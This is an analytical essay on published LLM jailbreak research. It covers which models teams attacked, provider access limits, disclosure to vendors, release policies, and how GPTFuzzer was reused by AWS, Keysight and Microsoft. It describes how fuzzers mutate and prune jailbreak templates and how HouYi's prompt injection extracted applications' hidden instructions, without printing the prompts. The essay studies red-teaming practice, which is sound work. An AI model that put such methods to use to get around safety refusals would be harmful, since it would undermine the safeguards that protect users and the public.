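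| March 2026 | TriageFuzz, by Chen and colleagues | Shandong | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemma (two versions), Llama 3 (two), Qwen2.5 (two sizes) | 2 of 9 |
| April 2026 | *TEMPLATEFUZZ* | Tianjin, Monash | GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-Chat, DeepSeek-Reasoner | Llama 2 (three sizes), Llama 3, Gemma 3 (two), Qwen2.5 (three), Qwen3 (two), DeepSeek-7B | 9 of 17 |

OpenAI is the only developer with a model in every row. The last column counts models rather than developers, so it makes the range of Chinese developers look wider than it was. All 16 Chinese entries from 2026 come from two developers, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and DeepSeek.

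In the whole table, 15 of the 19 Chinese entries are open-weight models, compared with 19 of the 44 other entries. Chinese models therefore became common targets mainly because researchers could download them. Ernie, the only Chinese chatbot in the early studies, does not appear again.

### How MasterKey treated Ernie

Deng and colleagues considered a Chinese chatbot from the start. For their review of providers' rules, they wanted services that had a detailed usage policy, were open to the public and ran on the provider's own model. They chose OpenAI, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Baidu's Ernie. (Bing Chat ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so they can't have applied the last condition strictly.)

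They then left Ernie out of the preliminary study of existing jailbreak prompts for two reasons. Few jailbreak prompts existed in Chinese, and simply translating the English ones might lose the subtleties that made them work. Repeated failed attempts on Ernie also led to account suspension.

The first reason is plausible but not decisive. The researchers wrote that Ernie handled English reasonably well, so they could have tried the original prompts. When they translated some prompts for a later trial, a few worked.

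Suspension was a more serious obstacle. The preliminary study required 17,000 queries per chatbot, and nearly all of them failed on some services. On Bard, the team counted only 27 successes. Running that study on a service that suspends accounts after repeated failures would take a large supply of accounts. Deng and colleagues mention no suspensions by Google or Microsoft.

Suspension can also distort the published record, because a provider that quickly suspends attackers will appear in fewer studies even if its model is no harder to jailbreak. Ernie's absence from the preliminary results is therefore not evidence of how well it would have resisted the prompts.

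For the later trial, the team sampled 20 jailbreak prompts from its experiments, translated them into simplified Chinese and combined them with 20 forbidden questions, which makes 400 pairings. The preliminary study had sent 17,000 queries to each chatbot. The researchers said they kept the later trial small because of rate limits and the risk of suspension.

They reported an average success rate of 6.45%, which probably means 129 successes in 2,000 queries, with five attempts at each of the 400 pairings. The description of the trial doesn't mention repeats, but the team says elsewhere in the paper that it repeated each experiment five times. With only one attempt per pairing, a rate of 6.45% would require 25.8 successes, which is impossible. Even 2,000 queries would be less than an eighth of the number in the preliminary study.

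The rate is also very uncertain because it comes from only 20 prompts. A single prompt that worked on every question would produce a rate of 5%, so one or two prompts could account for almost the entire result. Another sample of 20 might have scored close to zero or well above 10%. Ernie also accepted at most 600 tokens at a time, which may have ruled out some of the longer prompts.

In MasterKey's introduction, Deng and colleagues list Ernie as one of five chatbots they evaluated with 850 generated prompts, but Ernie received only 20 of them. Those 20 were translated, and the paper doesn't explain whether the team picked them at random or because they had worked earlier. The results therefore don't show that Ernie is safer than Bard or Bing Chat, where MasterKey's prompts succeeded about 14% of the time.

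### Two Chinese models in LLM-Fuzzer's transfer test

Yu and colleagues included Chinese models on more equal terms. They first searched for jailbreak templates that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna 7B, crediting a template only if it had successes on all three. They then tested the best five on twelve other models, using 100 new questions.

Two of the twelve models were Chinese: Baichuan-13B, from the start-up Baichuan, and ChatGLM2-6B, from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Each received at most 500 different prompts, while the search had used about 50,000 queries on each of its three models. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini had the same 500-prompt maximum, so the Chinese models were not singled out.

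On seven of the twelve models, including both Chinese ones, at least one of the five templates worked for more than 80% of the questions. Gemini 1.0 was the most resistant. Yu and colleagues suggest that Google had probably red-teamed it extensively.

The models' age fits the results at least as well as their country of origin. All seven models above 80% dated from summer 2023 or earlier. Four of the other five came out between December 2023 and February 2024: Gemini 1.0, a new version of GPT-4 and two Gemma models. The two Chinese models did no worse than American models of the same age, such as Llama 2 and PaLM 2.

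The team gives no particular reason for choosing Baichuan and ChatGLM2. Both were free to download and small enough to run on the team's server. They were also among the better-known Chinese open-weight models in mid-2023, when the team prepared its preprint.

### Qwen and DeepSeek in 2026

Qwen appears in all three projects from 2026, and DeepSeek in two of them. The table has no projects between August 2024 and January 2026, so it can't show exactly when these models became standard targets. They probably had by 2025, since a paper posted in January 2026 must rely largely on work from the year before.

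The data don't support the idea that researchers chose Chinese models because they were easier to jailbreak and so gave more impressive results. On one set of test questions, *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* reports average success rates of 91.8% on the five Chinese models and 85.0% on the ten others. Most of the difference comes from GPT-5 (60%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (67%). The other eight average 90.4%.

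Including Qwen2.5-7B, the larger Qwen model in the TriageFuzz paper, made the new method look less impressive against GPTFuzzer. With 25 queries per question, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 74% of questions against Qwen2.5-7B but only 3% against Llama 3 8B. TriageFuzz scored 94.5% and 88%, so its lead was about 20 points on Qwen and 85 on Llama, which suggests that the team didn't include the larger Qwen model to flatter its method.

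DeepSeek also became a tool for building attacks. The Mastermind team used DeepSeek V3 to plan its conversations, and the Tianjin team used DeepSeek-Chat to propose changes to chat templates. The Nanyang group and the Ant–Northwestern team had both used ChatGPT for similar work in 2023. Once a team has an account with a provider and code to query its model, it can test that model as a target with little extra effort. This could explain part of OpenAI's early dominance and DeepSeek's later popularity as targets.

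### Price and hardware

Price affected how intensively teams attacked each model. Yu and colleagues ran their long search on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was cheap, and tried only finished templates on GPT-4. They give price and query limits as reasons for not using GPT-4 as the judge. A model listed as a target may therefore have received 50,000 queries or only a few hundred.

For open-weight models, the main cost is hardware. Chen and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a single Nvidia processor with 96 gigabytes of memory. Besides the target, they needed a 13-billion-parameter open-weight model to write prompts and an 8-billion-parameter one to guide the search. At the usual two bytes per parameter, those two models take up about 42 gigabytes, which leaves room for a target of roughly 25 billion parameters at most, and less in practice because the programs also need working memory. All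 six open-weight targets had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

The Tianjin team had four Nvidia A800 processors and tested models of up to 70 billion parameters. Nvidia designed the A800 for the Chinese market after the United States restricted exports of the A100. Export controls evidently didn't prevent this kind of research, though they may have affected which models other Chinese groups could run.

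Qwen suited these teams partly because Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in many sizes, so a team could choose one that fitted its hardware or compare several. The Shandong team used the 3B and 7B versions, while the Tianjin team used versions from 7B to 32B.

But price and hardware don't explain why Chinese commercial services are so rare in the table. Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek's two commercial models appear only in *TEMPLATEFUZZ*. The Shandong team paid for access to three American models and tested no Chinese service, although a Chinese university could presumably open an account more easily with a Chinese company.

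### Restrictions by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has never officially offered its API in mainland China, but many developers there used it anyway. In June 2024, the company warned that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported countries on 9 July. Anthropic did not serve mainland China either. In September 2025, it extended its restrictions to companies that are more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate.

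Neither change clearly altered the choice of targets. All three projects from 2026 attacked an OpenAI model, and two attacked a version of Claude. The Shandong team, which had no author outside mainland China, tested both. The team mentions commercial APIs when describing its experiments but doesn't explain how it gained access.

The restrictions may have had effects that a list of targets doesn't show. A mainland team might have paid more for access through an intermediary, or relied on a co-author abroad. The three papers give mixed evidence on whether a foreign partner helps with access. Mastermind had an author in Singapore, where both companies sell their services, and it tested the most American models of the three, as well as the newest. But TemplateFuzz had an author in Australia, where both companies also operate, and it tested only GPT-4 from OpenAI and no version of Claude.

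The effect of Anthropic's ownership rule is especially hard to test because the rule came only four months before the Mastermind paper. The team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet although Anthropic had released newer models by then, but this is not clear evidence of lost access. The first newer model came out in May 2025, before the rule, so the team may have chosen its Claude version earlier.

Chen and colleagues treat access as a research problem. They argue that rate limits, usage quotas and prices make it unrealistic to send hundreds of queries for each question. Citing an OpenAI help page, they add that repeated failures can lead a provider to slow down or suspend an account. They don't report any suspensions of their own accounts.

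In 2023, the Nanyang group left out a target after a Chinese service suspended its access. In 2026, the risk of suspension by American services gave the Shandong team a reason to design a more efficient attack. Neither group had to switch to models from another country as a result.

### Old targets in new papers

When the Shandong team posted its paper in March 2026, GPT-3.5 Turbo was three years old, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were almost two. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025 and newer models since. The Mastermind team had published results on GPT-5 in January, so access alone can't explain why some 2026 papers left it out.

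The lag matters because results changed greatly from model to model. The Shandong team's own tests, with 25 queries per question, show this:

| Target | GPTFuzzer | TriageFuzz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 80.5% |

GPTFuzzer still looked useful on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it almost never succeeded on the two newer models within this budget, although it was designed for longer searches. TriageFuzz's success rate also fell, but much less. These results don't show how TriageFuzz would have done on GPT-5. Mastermind's rate fell from 93% on GPT-4o to 60% on GPT-5, and another method's could have fallen more or less.

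Researchers often keep old targets so that readers can compare new methods with earlier ones. The Tianjin team used Llama-2-7B-Chat to measure how much each part of TemplateFuzz contributed, and gave earlier work and the model's strong defences as its reasons. Llama 2 was nearly three years old by then, and few people would have chosen it for a new product, but it was popular with jailbreak researchers.

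Comparability is a weaker reason for attacking old models than it first appears. The Shandong and Tianjin teams both reran the earlier methods on their targets, so they could have compared all the methods fairly on newer models. Reusing an old model lets researchers check that their copy of an earlier method performs about as well as its inventors reported, but one old target would be enough for that.

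Early papers made GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna standard targets, and later teams kept testing them whether or not they were still widely used. This probably delayed the use of Chinese models as targets. Qwen2.5 may now become a standard target in the same way, since a team that wants to compare its results with those of the 2026 papers has a reason to test it.

### English questions and Chinese rules

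Ernie was hard to include in 2023, possibly because the early collections of jailbreak prompts came from English-speaking users of ChatGPT. Language explains much less about later choices, since Baichuan, ChatGLM2, Qwen and DeepSeek all understand English and researchers could test them without translating the prompts.

The Tianjin, Shandong and Mastermind teams all took their harmful requests from English-language test sets made mainly by researchers in the United States. The Tianjin team used 520 requests from AdvBench, and the other two teams used HarmBench. HarmBench's six categories include cybercrime, chemical and biological hazards, and harassment. None is specific to Chinese law, so the 2026 results show whether Qwen and DeepSeek refuse requests that American researchers considered harmful.

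Chinese rules forbid some things that American providers allow. Deng and colleagues compared usage policies and found that only Ernie's explicitly banned content harmful to national security and unity. In their tests, Ernie refused questions in nine of the ten categories, OpenAI's chatbots and Bard in five each, and Bing Chat in four. They suggest that the differences reflect the providers' intended uses, regulations and community norms.

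These counts are a rough guide, because the team wrote only five questions per category. Its published sample question for national security was about nuclear arsenals, and refusing such a question wouldn't show how Ernie handled Chinese politics.

The team kept only the four categories that every provider enforced, which excluded national security and unity from all the later tests, including the Ernie trial. MasterKey therefore can't show whether jailbreaks worked on the topics that most distinguished Ernie from its American competitors.

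Content rules could also have discouraged researchers in China from attacking Chinese models, perhaps because they didn't want to publish a domestic company's failures. Such caution might have played a part in 2023, but nothing in the papers confirms it, and it didn't stop later teams. The Tianjin researchers reported jailbreaking three Chinese commercial models and six open-weight ones, and named all nine. Political caution could still have affected the choice of questions. Using a standard American test set avoids the issue, although researchers everywhere use these sets for convenience.

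### Company interest

The companies do not seem to have used these projects mainly to test their own products. LLM-Fuzzer attacked no Ant models, Mastermind attacked no OPPO models, and the 2023 papers from Tencent, Alibaba and Meituan attacked mostly American models.

The early company papers attacked the same well-known American models as university teams did. MasterKey, which had no company authors or funding, chose very similar targets. A company could also benefit from finding flaws in a competitor's model, but that motive isn't needed to explain the choice of targets.

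Alibaba's S-Eval is the main exception among the papers discussed so far. It tested three Qwen models and a version of Ernie. A company partner already used the system, so testing Chinese products was part of its purpose. The paper shows that researchers could test a Chinese chatbot at some scale in 2024, at least with company staff on the team.

If a published attack doesn't include a company's models, that is only weak evidence about the company's interests, because it can test its own models internally and fix any flaws without telling anyone. Published papers are more likely to show which weaknesses a company was willing to discuss in public.

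### Market share or the make-up of the team

A simpler explanation for the whole pattern is that researchers attack the models people use. ChatGPT dominated public attention in 2023, and Qwen and DeepSeek had become popular worldwide by 2026. On this view, it matters little that many of the researchers worked in China, because teams elsewhere would have chosen the same models.

Deng and colleagues say that they chose their four main targets because these models were widely used and influential. More recently, in *SoK*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine jailbreak attacks and several defences on just two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Chinese model Qwen3.5-4B. All four authors worked at Florida International University and the paper lists no Chinese institution, so the choice of a Chinese model doesn't by itself show that a Chinese institution took part.

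The make-up of a team also does not predict its share of Chinese targets in the table. The Shandong team, the only one based entirely in mainland China, has the lowest share of the three from 2026, at two out of nine. Mastermind and TemplateFuzz both had authors abroad, but their shares are higher, at five out of 15 and nine out of 17.

But market share can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't account for why papers attacked Llama 2 in 2026, or why they omitted Ernie, which the Nanyang group had selected as a major provider before suspensions interfered. Market share can also be measured by chatbot users, paying developers or downloads, and these measures can point to different targets. Mia and colleagues argue that small models are attractive because they are cheap to run and suit local use, which is a reason to choose a popular small model even if the public prefers a different chatbot.

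Team composition might still affect which commercial services a project tests. TemplateFuzz is the only 2026 project in the table that tested Chinese services, and five of its six authors worked in Tianjin. They may have found these services easier to pay for, or more relevant to readers in China. They also had a practical reason to include DeepSeek-Chat, since they already used it to generate variants. One project isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

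Researchers most likely noticed a model because it was popular, tested it thoroughly if they had the access to do so, and kept using it in later papers out of habit. There is much less evidence that company interest or content rules influenced which models they chose, although content rules may have affected the questions.

To test whether market share or team composition explains which models were attacked, a researcher could compare papers from the same months by teams based entirely in China, teams based entirely elsewhere and mixed teams. The researcher would need to record each target, how many queries it received and whether the team had also used that model as a tool, along with monthly figures for downloads and paid API use. If market share explains the choices, the three groups should pick similar targets at any given time. If composition matters, their targets should still differ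 when the teams have similar budgets, hardware and test questions.

In July 2024, OpenAI blocked access from mainland China but not from Singapore. Researchers could also test whether this had an effect by comparing which models teams in the two places attacked before and after the block. If mainland teams turned away from OpenAI's models and Singaporean teams didn't, that would be much better evidence of an effect than the continued presence of GPT models in three papers. The comparison would have to allow for the delay between running an experiment and publishing it.

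A collection by Mia and colleagues would be a useful starting point. They searched for work from 2022 to 2026 and identified 116 distinct jailbreak attacks, including PAPILLON. That may still be too few for a precise answer. If half the attacks came from Chinese teams and half from others, comparing how many in each group targeted at least one Chinese model would reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more. Mixed teams would make the groups smaller, and available models change so quickly that different years would need separate comparisons.

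## How findings moved between universities and companies

Most of these teams hoped companies would use their work to learn about a weakness, find more weaknesses or train better defences. The best evidence that a company did so is its own account. A researcher's statement is weaker evidence, and a resemblance between a paper and a later product is weaker still, because two groups can have the same idea independently. By this standard, there is good evidence that American companies reused GPTFuzzer, but the evidence for private reports to chatbot developers comes mostly from the researchers themselves.

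### Reports to chatbot developers

Deng and colleagues write that they reported MasterKey's results to the developers of all the chatbots they tested and were "actively collaborating" with them on testing and possible defences. If so, companies that are not among the paper's authors or funders took part in the follow-up. But the paper gives no contact, date or resulting change to a chatbot. NTU Singapore's press release of December 2023 repeated that the team had reported the problems immediately, and quoted three team members but nobody from OpenAI, Google or Microsoft.

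Yu and colleagues also say they informed the developers before publication. They use nearly the same words in the preprint and the conference paper, although they tested more commercial models between the two versions, including Gemini 1.0. It is unclear whether they sent new reports about those models.

Both disclosures are therefore claims by the researchers. They are plausible, since security researchers routinely report what they find. A developer's silence would be weak evidence against the claims, because many companies have no procedure for acknowledging a jailbreak. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

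Piao and colleagues found jailbreaks in scope only 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 90% for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. These percentages must refer to a subset of the 264 companies, because 27% of 264 is 71, and only 48 companies mentioned AI. The study also suggests that companies clarified their rules after academics took up the subject. The 2023 teams were probably reporting jailbreaks to companies that had not yet decided whether jailbreaks counted as vulnerabilities.

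Reporting could still be difficult in 2026. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives one team's account of contacting Anthropic and OpenAI. The team wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again in May, and says it received no meaningful feedback. It got a more useful response when it wrote to individual Anthropic researchers, whose addresses it had found on published papers. One of them promised to pass a detailed report to the relevant teams. OpenAI's support staff thanked the team and said the findings had gone to the people responsible.

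Chinese developers now receive such reports too. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) says its team sent technical reports to DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in January 2026, and that the process was still under way when the paper was submitted. *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, by researchers at Tianjin and Monash, reports that they privately notified affected developers, including Meta and Alibaba Cloud, and waited three months before publishing. Such a delay is less useful for open-weight models than for hosted chatbots, because a developer like Alibaba can train its next Qwen model differently but can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

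*ADVERSA* (2026) jailbroke models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without notifying any company, on the grounds that the general techniques were already well known.

### Ten confirmations from 31 applications

The Nanyang group had more success with companies that build products on language models. In June 2023, between its prompt study and MasterKey, it posted *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023). In prompt injection, a user's input overrides the instructions that an application's developer has given the model. The paper describes HouYi, a tool that adjusts its inputs according to an application's responses. None of the 11 authors worked for a company. They included the two Huazhong researchers who later worked on MasterKey.

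The team tested 36 commercial applications, such as writing assistants and business-analysis tools, and found 31 of them vulnerable. It gave HouYi up to five tasks on each application and tried each task five times. An application counted as vulnerable if HouYi succeeded at least once. This definition is generous because the tasks included writing a short program, which some general-purpose assistants would do for any user. In a pilot study, the team had discounted chatbots that merely answered an unrelated question. Some of the 31 may therefore have had only a minor problem.

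Liu and colleagues report that ten vendors confirmed the findings, and they name three with the companies' permission: Notion, Parea and Writesonic. The researchers are still the source for these confirmations, but a named company can contradict a false claim, so this is better evidence than an unnamed developer's interest in MasterKey.

The results for each application also suggest which findings vendors took seriously. HouYi got 13 of the 31 applications to reveal their hidden instructions. Vendors confirmed nine of those 13 cases but only one of the other 18, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

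Vendors have reason to care about leaked instructions, since a competitor could use them to copy the product. The researchers showed this by building an imitation of Writesonic from its leaked instructions, which gave answers very similar to the original's. Writesonic's developers confirmed the leak and its possible consequences. But the researchers may also have pursued these cases harder. They couldn't tell from outside whether a model had revealed its real instructions or invented some, so they needed the vendors to check.

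Jailbreaks give a developer less to check than prompt injection does. The developer of a chatbot can see that it answered a forbidden question, but may regard this as a known limitation of language models. Prompt injection can expose a company's property or let strangers use computing power that the company pays for. I think this explains much of why HouYi reports ten confirmations and MasterKey reports no named ones. The number of companies matters too, since 31 vendors might have replied about HouYi's findings, compared with only a few for MasterKey.

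*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), a later study, had a similar response rate. Its researchers reported prompt-injection flaws in email assistants to 67 vendors, and 22 (33%) acknowledged them, compared with 32% for HouYi. All four suppliers of software frameworks replied, but only 18 of the 63 application vendors did. The reports also led to 16 CVE identifiers, which are entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.

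The flaws were still unfixed when the researchers published, so they withheld the CVE numbers to avoid helping attackers. HouYi's ten confirmations show only that the vendors accepted the findings, not that they fixed the problems.

### China's vulnerability-reporting rules

Researchers in mainland China also have to consider the country's rules on security vulnerabilities in network products, which took effect in September 2021. Suppliers of these products must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules encourage outside researchers to report to the ministry too, but don't require it. They generally bar researchers from publishing a vulnerability before the supplier has a fix, and from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the supplier.

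The rules apply to hardware and software and don't mention language models. They could fairly easily cover flaws like those found with HouYi, which lie in applications and can expose information. It is less clear whether a jailbreak counts, because the software is working normally when a model answers a forbidden question, and no patch will reliably stop the model from answering a reworded version. If jailbreaks did count, cross-border teams would have to work out whether a researcher in Tianjin could tell a co-author in Australia about an unpublished weakness in Qwen.

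The TemplateFuzz ethics statement cites the researchers' institutional standards and a professional code of ethics, but not these rules. Their private report to Alibaba Cloud and three-month delay resemble what researchers are expected to do under the rules, but security researchers elsewhere do the same by custom, so the delay isn't evidence that the rules influenced them.

### What the teams released

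Publishing reaches companies that a private report would miss, but it also reaches attackers. The teams drew the line in different places.

| Paper | Released | Held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deng and colleagues (MasterKey) | The 85 collected prompts, the test questions and training instructions | The full set of generated prompts |
| Yu and colleagues (LLM-Fuzzer) | Code and the trained judge | Generated templates, except to verified academic email addresses |
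| *TEMPLATEFUZZ* | Code and evaluation scripts | "Jailbreak-inducing outputs" |
| *ADVERSA* | A repository without the successful prompts | Exact prompts and two of the test objectives, except on request |
| *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* | A database of attack features and prompt templates | Not specified |

In *GPTFUZZER*, the Ant and Northwestern team made the fullest case for publishing attacks. They argued that developers can use them to test and strengthen their models, and that secrecy would achieve little because the methods are simple enough for any determined group to reproduce. They considered the added harm minimal because templates written by ordinary users already worked so well.

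The last of these arguments was stronger for some models than for others. On ChatGPT, the existing templates worked well enough that an attacker gained little from a fuzzer. On Llama 2, however, the fuzzer gave attackers something new, because it succeeded on most of the questions where every existing template had failed.

*ADVERSA* states the misuse objection that publishing a prompt's exact wording can help attackers without a comparable benefit to research. Readers can learn what kind of prompt succeeded and which defences failed without being able to copy the prompt. On this view, researchers should publish the general finding and share the text only with people who have a reason to need it.

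The LLM-Fuzzer team withheld its templates but released the program that writes them, a compromise that gives limited protection. At the cost per query implied by the paper, a search of 50,000 queries on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $11. The real cost may have been higher, but someone who could run the program had little need for the team's templates. Withholding them mainly stopped people who could not or would not run it.

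The stated policy also excluded some of the people the team wanted to help. Company safety researchers don't usually have academic email addresses, so they couldn't get the templates, though they could use the code, as an attacker could. A rule based on applicants' intentions would serve companies better, but intentions are much harder to check than email addresses.

The TemplateFuzz policy has a similar weakness. It is unclear whether "jailbreak-inducing outputs" means the models' harmful responses, the altered chat templates or both. Even if the team withheld the altered templates, others could use its public code to produce new ones. The three-month delay was probably the more useful precaution, because it gave the developers time to prepare before the team released the code.

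### How withholding affected comparisons

Deng and colleagues said they would withhold MasterKey's full collection until the developers had properly addressed the problems. They didn't set a date or explain who would decide. Other researchers who wanted to compare their methods with MasterKey had to imitate it from the published description.

For *GPTFUZZER*, Yu and colleagues took the most effective human-written template and asked ChatGPT to rewrite it five times, using an instruction from the MasterKey paper. Together, the five rewrites succeeded on fewer than 20% of questions on the Llama 2 models. The team concluded that rewriting works poorly because it does not use feedback from the attack.

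This criticism is fair to the imitation but not to MasterKey, because the Nanyang group had used the rewriting instruction to prepare training data for a model that learned from feedback. A reader who saw only the comparison would misunderstand how MasterKey worked, and probably how well it worked.

FuzzLLM, from a team in Irvine and Wuhan, also recreated only the rewriting step, so two of the field's earliest comparisons tested something simpler than the method they named. The Nanyang group could have avoided this by sharing its trained model privately with other researchers, though it would have had to decide which ones to trust. Its caution may have kept some working prompts away from attackers, but it made other groups' research less reliable.

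GPTFuzzer's code was public, so later teams could run the tool and measure their own work against it. This probably helped make it a standard point of comparison, even though newer methods soon did better.

### Amazon's version of GPTFuzzer

The clearest case of industrial reuse is *TurboFuzzLLM*. Its five authors all worked in the United States at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. They write that they found GPTFuzzer the "most fitting to our needs" and kept its overall workflow. This account comes from the company's own staff, so the evidence for the transfer doesn't depend on a claim by Ant or Northwestern.

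The AWS team wanted large numbers of successful attack prompts, and the harmful responses they produced, to find weaknesses and develop defences. GPTFuzzer suited this purpose because it needs only black-box access and its templates work with any question. The team thanks the science group of Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use language models from several developers. A tool that can test any model in the same way would clearly be useful to AWS, but the paper doesn't establish that AWS uses TurboFuzzLLM to test Bedrock.

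The team found that GPTFuzzer used too many queries and succeeded too rarely. It tried every new template on every question, and its templates often succeeded on the same easy questions while leaving the harder ones unanswered. TurboFuzzLLM stops asking a question once a template gets an answer, and abandons a template that fails on its first few questions. It also has more ways to vary a template and learns which work best.

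The AWS team compared GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM on 200 harmful questions, with an average of 20 queries per question. Both tools used the same judge and the same model for writing variants. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, both succeeded on every question. On the newer GPT-4o, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 28% and TurboFuzzLLM on 98%.

Most of TurboFuzzLLM's advantage on GPT-4o came from saving queries. Without the rule for abandoning weak templates, TurboFuzzLLM's success rate dropped from 98% to 31%. GPTFuzzer's original search could still find jailbreaks on this newer model, but it needed many more queries. Its success rate rose from 28% to 69% when the team allowed five times as many. GPT-4o has since been superseded, so the figures are more useful for comparing the two tools than for judging current models.

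The team also tried using the attacks for defence. It collected 1,171 prompts that had worked on Google's open-weight Gemma 7B, paired each with a safe response, and trained the model on the pairs. TurboFuzzLLM's success rate against the retrained model fell from 100% to 26%, and each success took about 76 queries instead of seven. On a second set of questions, the earlier templates' success rate fell from 100% to 35%.

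These results probably overstate the benefit. The team retested the model on the same two sets of questions that the training prompts came from. TurboFuzzLLM had succeeded on every question in both sets, so the model had already seen all the test questions in training, each with a safe response. The retests show that it learned from the examples, but not how well it would handle new questions. They also didn't measure whether it had begun to refuse harmless requests.

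The AWS team says it tested many more models from different developers but left out the results, partly because of "business constraints". It says the results would not have changed its conclusions, but readers can't check this. AWS sells other developers' models, so it has an obvious reason not to publish which ones failed. The team's statement is unusually direct evidence that commercial interests affected what a team published, though it comes from an American company rather than a Chinese one.

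AWS restricted its templates to "verified researchers", a broader group than people with academic email addresses. The Tianjin and Monash researchers adapted GPTFuzzer and AWS's TurboFuzzLLM and tested them alongside TemplateFuzz on Llama 2, using 50 questions and up to 100 queries for each. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 15 questions, TurboFuzzLLM on 33 and TemplateFuzz on 47. The comparison favours TemplateFuzz, which could change formatting that the other two leave alone. GPTFuzzer's method had gone from a Chinese company and a US university to an American company and back to China in less than three years.

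### Other companies' testing tools

Keysight, an American maker of test equipment, has put GPTFuzzer's approach into a commercial product. In *Breaking LLMs with Fuzzing*, published in June 2026, the company announced eight new simulated attacks for BreakingPoint, which customers use to test whether their network defences can detect or block malicious traffic. Each simulation picks a harmful question and sends it in five differently worded prompts. Keysight credits GPTFuzzer by name and links to its preprint and code, so the recipient has also documented this transfer.

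Keysight was less careful with the original results. Its announcement credits GPTFuzzer with a success rate above 90% on ChatGPT, which it describes as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The preprint reports only a little over 60% for GPT-4, the stronger model, even though it counts a question as answered if any of five templates worked.

Keysight also ran GPTFuzzer on three open-weight models, using 50 questions, and reports success rates of 100% on Vicuna 13B, 75.8% on Llama 2 7B and 2% on gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The Llama figure can't be a simple share of 50 questions, because 75.8% of 50 is 37.9.

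The 2% for gpt-oss-120b represents a single success. In Keysight's published example for this model, a car owner who wants to protect their car asks how thieves break into cars. Many people would consider this a reasonable question, so if this was the one success, GPTFuzzer may not have obtained anything harmful from the model.

In the retest, a tool that had been public for almost three years still worked well on two old models, because nobody can update the copies in circulation, but it hardly worked on a newer one. Publishing an attack may therefore do less lasting harm where developers keep replacing their models. The evidence is limited, since one company tested only three models, and AWS's results show that a better version of the tool could still succeed on a model from 2024.

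Microsoft has also reused the method in PyRIT, its open-source toolkit for red teaming. The toolkit includes a fuzzer whose code credits GPTFuzzer and names the four researchers from Northwestern and Ant.

The link to Chinese companies' own tools is less certain. Ant Group offers a platform for testing models, and Tencent has released AI-Infra-Guard, which checks AI systems for security problems. Ant's platform could plausibly draw on GPTFuzzer, which Ant helped to produce, but this is an inference from the company's name being attached to both.

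### People and testing standards

GPTFuzzer's paper and public repository were evidently enough for AWS and Keysight to reuse it without hiring anyone from the original team. None of the five AWS authors had worked on GPTFuzzer. The same may not hold for companies without experienced engineers.

People can carry knowledge that a paper leaves out, such as which experiments failed. Jiahao Yu's internship at Ant Group is the best-documented route for such knowledge. Ant could have learned how the fuzzer behaved, and Yu could have learned what a company's security researchers needed. The papers document the internship but not what either side learned from it.

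A researcher's later job also doesn't prove that a finding moved. If a student who had worked on jailbreaks joined a company's safety team, the company would gain someone who knew the subject, but it might assign that person to other work. Proof would require a later paper, product or patent in which the person used the finding. Author lists are a poor way to date ties between institutions, because they can change between versions of a paper. *GPTFUZZER* cites the HouYi study with nine authors, while the version described above has 11. The two additional authors are from Indiana University, so a reader of the later version could wrongly conclude that they had been involved from the start.

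Companies can also pass on what they have learned by helping to write standards. In April 2024, the World Digital Technology Academy, based in Geneva, published a method for testing the security of large language models. Ant Group led the drafting. Experts from Tencent and other companies contributed to this standard or to a companion one on generative AI applications. The method classifies attacks partly by how much the attacker knows about the model, a distinction security researchers had used for decades. Ant's experience with GPTFuzzer may have informed the draft, but the overlap in subject doesn't prove it.

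China's national standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It calls on providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and to check samples of their model's answers. At least 90% of the sampled answers have to be acceptable. Providers also need one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer, to keep a model from passing by refusing everything.

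Testing a model on a sample of questions measures something different from fuzzing it. A model could give acceptable answers to 95% of the sampled questions and still fail on nearly all of them once an attacker had tried a few hundred variants of each. In S-Eval, Alibaba and Zhejiang University found a similar gap between results for plain questions and for repeated attacks. A provider could add a fuzzer's templates to its question bank, but would have to keep replacing them as the model changed.
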